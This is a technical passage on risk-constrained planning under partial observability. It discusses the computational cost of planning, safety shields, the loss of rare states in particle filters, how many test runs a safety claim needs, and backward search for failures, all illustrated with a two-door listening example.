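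With positive costs, the optimum can still grow doubly exponentially with the number of states, as it does in the loops of prime length. On mazes with 11 to 16 states, the exact version came within 10% of the optimum in 0.3 to 17 seconds. It timed out after 20 minutes on all the larger problems, where an approximate version took 1 to 18 minutes.

### How many simulations a planner needs

A stricter limit increases computation partly because it requires a longer horizon. In the doors example, 99% of runs reach a lead of two within 8 listens, but it takes 11 listens for the same share to reach a lead of three, so the number of possible report sequences rises from 256 to 2,048.

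In the worst case, the effort grows much faster than this. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) constructs a tree in which the only path to the best reward passes a series of exits with smaller rewards. UCT needs a number of simulations at least doubly exponential in the tree's depth to find the best reward. A long safe detour past tempting shortcuts could cause the same difficulty.

Informative observations help. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives an algorithm whose running time is at most

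H × (O × A)^(C log(SH/ε) / g⁴)

for H steps, O observations, A actions, S states and an error of ε, where C is a constant. The number g measures how well observations distinguish different beliefs. For listening at the doors, g is 0.7 with 85% accuracy and 0.3 with 65%, which makes the exponent about 30 times as large.

More accurate risk estimates require more simulations. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that the error of a Monte Carlo estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many. Smaller risks also need more simulations for the same relative accuracy. For a standard error of one-tenth of the risk, a planner needs about 570 simulations when the risk is 0.15, 3,200 when it is 0.030 and 18,000 when it is 0.0055. These figures assume that every simulation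 follows the same plan, but a search also simulates alternative plans.

A search also keeps changing its choice of actions as it learns, so its simulations aren't independent samples. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, derive an error bound that allows for this. They replace the logarithm in POMCP's exploration bonus with a power of the visit count, which makes the planner return more often to neglected actions. With their default setting, after n simulations the bound is

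|estimated value − best value| ≤ (2β/δ₁)^(1/ξ) / √n + grouping error

with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, where δ₂ is the probability that the bound on the grouping error fails. The constants β and ξ describe how often large errors occur. β depends on the horizon, the number of actions, the gap between the best action and the next best, and the number and smallest probability of the observations.

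When observations are continuous, the same reading almost never occurs twice, so the planner would visit each history only once. Kong and Indelman's planner therefore replaces each reading with the nearest of a growing set of representative readings, which introduces the grouping error. If values change in proportion to the distance between readings, halving this error takes roughly twice as many representatives for a one-dimensional sensor and eight times as many for a three-dimensional one. In their experiment, the number of representatives could grow only with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the error would take about 4 times as many visits for the one-dimensional sensor and 64 times as many for the three-dimensional one.

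They calculated the bound for a robot on a line, with a horizon of three steps and 5,000 simulations. At 90% confidence the bound was 2.02, although the total reward can only lie between 0 and about 2.85. The sampling term contributes about 0.10 and the grouping error 1.92. They also set β to 2, although the theorem proves only that a suitable constant exists.

The analysis is more useful for showing how errors scale than for certifying a planner. It also bounds errors in value rather than risk. If a designer applied the sampling term to a probability of disaster, with the same constants at 80% confidence, limiting the error to 0.005 would require more than a million simulations.

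### When removing actions saves work

Removing unsafe actions shrinks the search tree, which can save more computation than the safety test uses. If there are four actions at every history and the test always removes one, a full tree of ten levels has about one-eighteenth as many histories at the bottom. Even a test that doubled the work per history would reduce the total work in a tree of three or more levels. But if it removed an action at only one history in ten, the ten-level tree would shrink by just 22%, and the test would add more work than it saved. A Monte Carlo planner saves less than in these examples because it already spends little time on actions that look bad.

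The amount of computation also depends on where the planner applies the test. With four actions and 10,000 particles, the root test of Sheng and colleagues takes 40,000 simulated steps, as many as 2,000 simulations of 20 steps each. That adds little for a planner that runs 40,000 simulations per decision, but for one that runs 500, the test would take more computation than the search. If the planner instead tests every simulated step, the computation spent on testing grows with the size of the search.

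In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022), the planner tests actions against only a necessary condition on the way down the tree. This test can reject an action early, but the planner must check the surviving actions again on the way back up.

Restricting the search to allowed actions sometimes removes no actions. In the larger problems that Chatterjee and colleagues tested, the target was reachable from every state, so every action was allowed. Computing the allowed actions took 79 seconds on the largest problem, and the search was no faster than one without the restriction.

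### Choosing the three numbers together

The risk limit, the horizon and the number of simulations affect one another, so a designer shouldn't set them separately. The following order is a suggestion based on the results above, not an established method.

1. Start from the total harm that is acceptable. If 1,000 runs may destroy ten agents on average, the run-level limit is 0.01. If someone's life depends on a particular run, apply the limit at every history.

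2. Check whether any policy can meet the limit. If the start is in the winning region and the cheapest route with no risk is affordable, use that route. Otherwise, look for a policy with a small positive risk. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that if any policy keeps the probability of staying safe above a given level, some policy with finite memory does too. It therefore makes sense to try policies with more and more memory, although no general method can tell when to give up.

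3. Find the cost of limits on either side of the chosen one. At the doors, a limit of 0.01 falls between leads of two and three. Always waiting for a lead of three takes 0.29 more listens than the mixture that uses the whole limit, and it nearly halves the risk.

4. Choose a horizon that lets nearly every run finish, and decide what happens to the rest. If the agent must open a door after 11 listens, 0.8% of runs end with a lead of only one. This raises the overall risk from 0.0055 to 0.0066.

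5. Choose the number of simulations from the gap between the plan's risk and the limit. To put the limit three standard errors above a risk of 0.0066, the designer needs about 5,300 simulations. Allowing two more listens lowers the risk to 0.0059 and the number of simulations to about 3,200. The mixture leaves no gap, so no number of simulations could confirm that it meets the limit. The designer should run these simulations afresh on the chosen plan, because a search tends to favor plans whose risk it has underestimated.

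6. Measure how long each decision takes, then double the search effort and see whether the chosen action changes. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *POMDPPlanners*, provide software for running such comparisons and tuning planners automatically. For discrete problems, *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) offers another stopping rule, a guaranteed bound on how far the current plan's value is from the best possible.

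If the planner is still too slow, the designer can compute more of the policy in advance or return to step 3 and accept a longer plan that is easier to check. The agent also needs a safe default action in case time runs out before any plan has passed the check. At the doors it can keep listening, but a moving vehicle may need a braking maneuver that the designer has checked beforehand.

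## Testing a planner or learner that is meant to be safe

After setting the risk limit and the search effort, the designer still needs to test the system. It makes sense to check the model first, then the state estimate, then the allowed actions, and finally the whole system in complete runs, because each part relies on the ones before it.

The last step is necessary even if all the parts pass. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a method that selects recorded data for a learner to imitate and certifies that no more than a set share of it is unsafe. In one simulated task, 14.5% of the selected data was unsafe, below the limit of 25%, but the policy that imitated this data had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

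### Checking the parts

The designer can check the model by replaying logs from the real equipment and confirming that the model assigns a positive probability to every recorded event. A simulator built from the same model can't reveal a missing transition. Logs can also miss a rare transition. One that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 logged runs.

To check the agent's state estimate, the tester needs a simulator or test rig in which the true state is known. If the agent tracks a belief support, the true state must always be in it. If it tracks probabilities, they should match how often the states actually occur. In the two-door example, when the agent assigns a probability of 0.03 to the hazard being behind the door it is about to open, the hazard should be there about 3% of the time.

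A separate program can check the allowed actions by going through each support in the winning region and confirming that no allowed action leads out of the region and that every state still has a path to the target. This is simpler than computing the region, but a large region may have too many supports to check. Small problems with known answers are also useful tests. In the door problem, for example, a shield with a history-level limit of 0.05 should block opening a door after one report and allow it at a lead of two reports.

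### How particle beliefs lose rare states

Many planners treat their sample of particles as the true belief, as *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for POMDPs* (2013) describes. Suppose the true belief gives probability 0.01 to a state in which the next action would be fatal. A sample of 200 independent particles misses that state with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. When it does, the planner treats the action as safe, and so does a shield that tests only the particles, like the one Sheng and colleagues use during search. Planners do use samples of about this size, such as the 250 particles in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2023).

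The problem can get worse during a run. After each observation, a typical particle filter gives more weight to the particles that make that observation more likely, then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. A rare state can disappear in any of these draws. If the hazard never moves and the observations give no information about it, the chance that no particles containing it remain rises from 13% to about 73% after ten of these draws.

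In the door example, the risk at a lead of three is 0.0055, so about a third of the time a fresh sample of 200 particles contains none with the hazard on the right. When that happens, more listening can't correct the error, because the filter can only copy the particles it has. Even if the next ten reports are all "hazard on the right", every particle will still have the hazard on the left.

There are several remedies, each with a cost:

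- Use more particles. Reducing the chance of missing a hazard of probability 0.01 to one in a thousand takes 688 independent particles, and a hazard of probability 0.001 takes 6,905. Computation grows in proportion.
- Add new particles that match the latest action and observation, which *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) calls particle injection. This can bring back a lost state, but it can distort the probabilities if the new particles don't also fit the earlier history.
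- Sample only some of the variables and calculate the rest exactly. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Rao-Blackwellized POMDP Planning*, found that this kept the belief accurate with fewer particles and improved planning for the same computation, in a simulated navigation task without GPS. The model must have a part that a computer can solve exactly or nearly so.
- Keep the full belief support alongside the particles and use it to decide which actions to allow. The planner in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (2016) stores the support at each history in its search tree. When a simulation goes beyond the tree, the planner has to update the support at every step.

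A planner can also sample dangerous states more often than their probability warrants. Thrun, Langford and Verma, in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, draw particles in proportion to probability multiplied by a risk factor, which measures how much harm would result from losing track of the state. If the hazard of probability 0.01 has a risk factor of 20 and everything else has a factor of 1, the hazard gets about 34 of the 200 particles. The planner must then divide each particle's weight by its risk factor, or it will overestimate the danger.

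Thrun and colleagues tested their new particle filter on sensor data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where some areas were off limits because the robot might hurt someone. After the robot was moved to a new place without warning, a simple planner broke the boundaries an average of 57 times with the new filter and 96 times with an ordinary one. In a simulated test of wheel faults on a rover, the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the new one made almost none with 1,000. The researchers tuned the costs by hand for the rover test. The new filter also leaves fewer particles for ordinary states, and it can't track a hazard that is missing from the model.

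### How many clean runs a claim needs

If each run has probability p of disaster, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below some limit, the tester needs enough disaster-free runs that a system exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all without a disaster.

| Claimed risk | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
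|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| below 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that, by the same rule, a claim of one failure in a billion runs would need about three billion runs without a failure.

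The tester has to choose the column in advance. Suppose a tester plans to stop after 59 clean runs but, after one failure, decides to continue to 93. A system with a risk of exactly 0.05 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. Testers who want to look at results as they arrive can use "anytime-valid" bounds, which remain correct whenever the test stops but need somewhat more runs.

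A test that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable systems. The agent that waits for a lead of two has a risk of 0.030, which meets a limit of 0.05, but it gets through 59 runs without a disaster only 16% of the time. With a lead of three, it passes 72% of the time. A longer test that allows some failures is fairer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the interval

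p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂/n)

where p̂ is the observed failure rate and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With 650 runs, the upper end stays below 0.05 if there are no more than 23 failures, and the agent with a lead of two passes about 80% of the time. Since about 20 of those runs end in disaster, this test belongs in a simulator.

The test conditions also have to occur as often as they will in use. If the tester always puts the hazard on the left, an agent that always opens the right-hand door passes every run, even though its risk in use is 0.5. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't follow the operating distribution.

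*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After f failures in n trials, the average of the updated distribution is (f + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 for zero, one and two failures in 1,000 trials. These are best estimates, not upper limits. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit is still about 0.003.

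Testing parts separately makes the combined upper limit on the probability of failure too pessimistic, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. If a sensor and a controller each pass 59 tests, adding their limits gives 0.10, whereas 59 runs of the whole system without a failure give a limit of 0.05.

### Why the final test needs fresh runs

These numbers apply to a policy that the designer chose before the test. Suppose the designer tests 20 policies for 59 runs each and keeps one that had no failures. If every policy has a 0.05 risk of failure in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one policy has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.95⁵⁹)²⁰ ≈ 0.63. The chosen policy's record is then partly due to luck, and the designer can't tell how much from the same runs.

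*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) avoids this by setting aside data for a single safety test of one candidate policy. It also warns that with little data, the search tends to find a policy that seems certain to pass the safety test but then fails it.

If the policy fails and the designer changes it, the next test should use new data. This takes a lot of data, so *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) reuses test data. It acknowledges that reuse adds a subtle error, but finds that this error can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming that the environment doesn't change.

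The alternative is to make the test stricter for every candidate. With 20 policies, each would need 117 clean runs instead of 59 to keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. That is 2,340 runs in total, so testing one chosen policy afresh usually takes fewer runs. *SNPL* (2025) reduces the data needed by narrowing the candidates in a way that depends only weakly on any one data point. It then corrects the confidence bounds for the selection and keeps the existing policy if no candidate passes.

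### Searching backward from a disaster

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a fast statistical model to the simulator's results and uses it to choose which conditions to try next. *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure and looks for beliefs that could lead to it under a given policy.

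The policy has to take the form of "alpha vectors". Each vector belongs to an action and lists the expected reward in each state. The agent averages each vector over its belief and takes the action with the highest result. The search starts from a final belief that is certain of the undesired state, and repeats these steps:

1. Sample an observation that the agent could have received on arriving at this belief.
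2. Choose the action that came before it, using a backward version of the usual exploration rule.
3. Solve a linear program for the earlier beliefs at which the policy would choose that action and which the observation would turn into the later belief, or something close to it. The program also requires the observation to have at least a certain probability.
4. Sample one of these earlier beliefs and continue from there.

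For each belief it finds, the method multiplies the probabilities of the observations along the recorded path to the disaster. During a run, it can also estimate the danger at other beliefs by looking up the nearest belief in the tree.

The result leaves out other paths to the same disaster. Suppose the agent at the doors has heard one report of "hazard on the left" and will open a door at a lead of two. On the shortest path to death, the next report agrees and the agent opens the right-hand door, with a probability of 0.745 × 0.030 ≈ 0.022. If the next report conflicts, the agent may still die behind that door later, and including these longer paths raises the probability to 0.026. Yildiz and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds.

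They tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid and on a simulated car turning left at a junction. In the grid, moves succeed 70% of the time and the agent observes its position correctly 90% of the time. In the driving problem, the agent doesn't know what another car will do. The search found 3,187 beliefs that could lead to a penalty cell in the grid and 5,261 that could lead to a collision. They then retrained each policy with these beliefs added to its training set. The table gives the probability of reaching the undesired state from the beliefs in the tree.

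| Task | Time before the disaster | Average, original policy | Average, retrained | Highest, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 step | 20.3% | 5.1% | 27.6% |
| Grid | 5 steps | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Car | 0.1 s | 61.6% | 34.5% | 52.3% |
| Car | 0.5 s | 19.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Car | 2.0 s | 5.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Retraining helped most when the policy still had time to avoid the danger. However, Yildiz and colleagues measured this improvement on the same beliefs they used for retraining. In the grid, they also tested beliefs sampled around those and found an average improvement of about 8 percentage points, but this isn't an independent test either. Some other rows of their results for the original car policy list a median above the maximum, so at least some of those figures must be wrong. The reward penalized the car for waiting, but they don't report how often the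 retrained car completed its turn.

A high value in the tree is a useful warning, but a low one doesn't show that a belief is safe, because the search may have missed the main route to disaster. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the true risk won't rise, although Yildiz and colleagues claim it does. For example, the bound could fall from 0.04 to 0.01 while the true risk rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The tree also doesn't show how often the agent reaches these beliefs from its normal starting point. The method therefore seems most useful for choosing where to start extra test runs. Ordinary runs are still needed to estimate the overall risk.

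### Signs of failure

A system can also fail without causing a disaster, and the way it fails often indicates which part to check.

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed action is left | The agent has left the winning region, local shields conflict, or the safety test is too strict | The last support or belief at which some action was allowed |
| The agent gathers information endlessly | The limit is too strict for the sensor, or the observations can't settle the question | Whether the belief is still changing |
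| The agent never reaches the target | It is stuck in a cycle of allowed actions, or the model contains a route that doesn't exist | Whether the same supports keep recurring |
| The model calls an observation impossible | The model lacks a transition, the sensor is faulty, or the particles have lost the true state | The same history with an exact support update |
| Violations cluster after one kind of history | The limit holds only on average, or the model or belief is wrong in that situation | The failure rate for each kind of history |

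A little arithmetic makes some of these signs easy to recognise. An agent that listens at the doors until one leads by two reports should still be listening after 20 reports in only about one run in 860,000. If a tester sees this, the agent's hearing is almost certainly less accurate than the model specifies, or the program is applying the wrong limit.

An "impossible" observation, meaning one that no particle can produce, can stop the agent altogether. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes an update, used by some planners, that simulates the last action repeatedly and keeps only the results that match the observation, until there are enough particles. If no result can match, the update never finishes. A tester can find the fault by also updating the support exactly. If the exact support is empty too, the model or the sensor is wrong. Otherwise, the particles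 have lost the true state.

Violations can cluster even when the overall risk is within its limit. With the weighted coin described earlier, the agent opens a door after a single report in 17% of runs, and those runs account for half of all disasters. The total risk is still 0.05, so a tester who counts only the total will miss the pattern. But if the tester tries enough ways of grouping the runs, some cluster will appear by chance, so the tester needs to confirm any cluster in new runs before anyone changes the policy.
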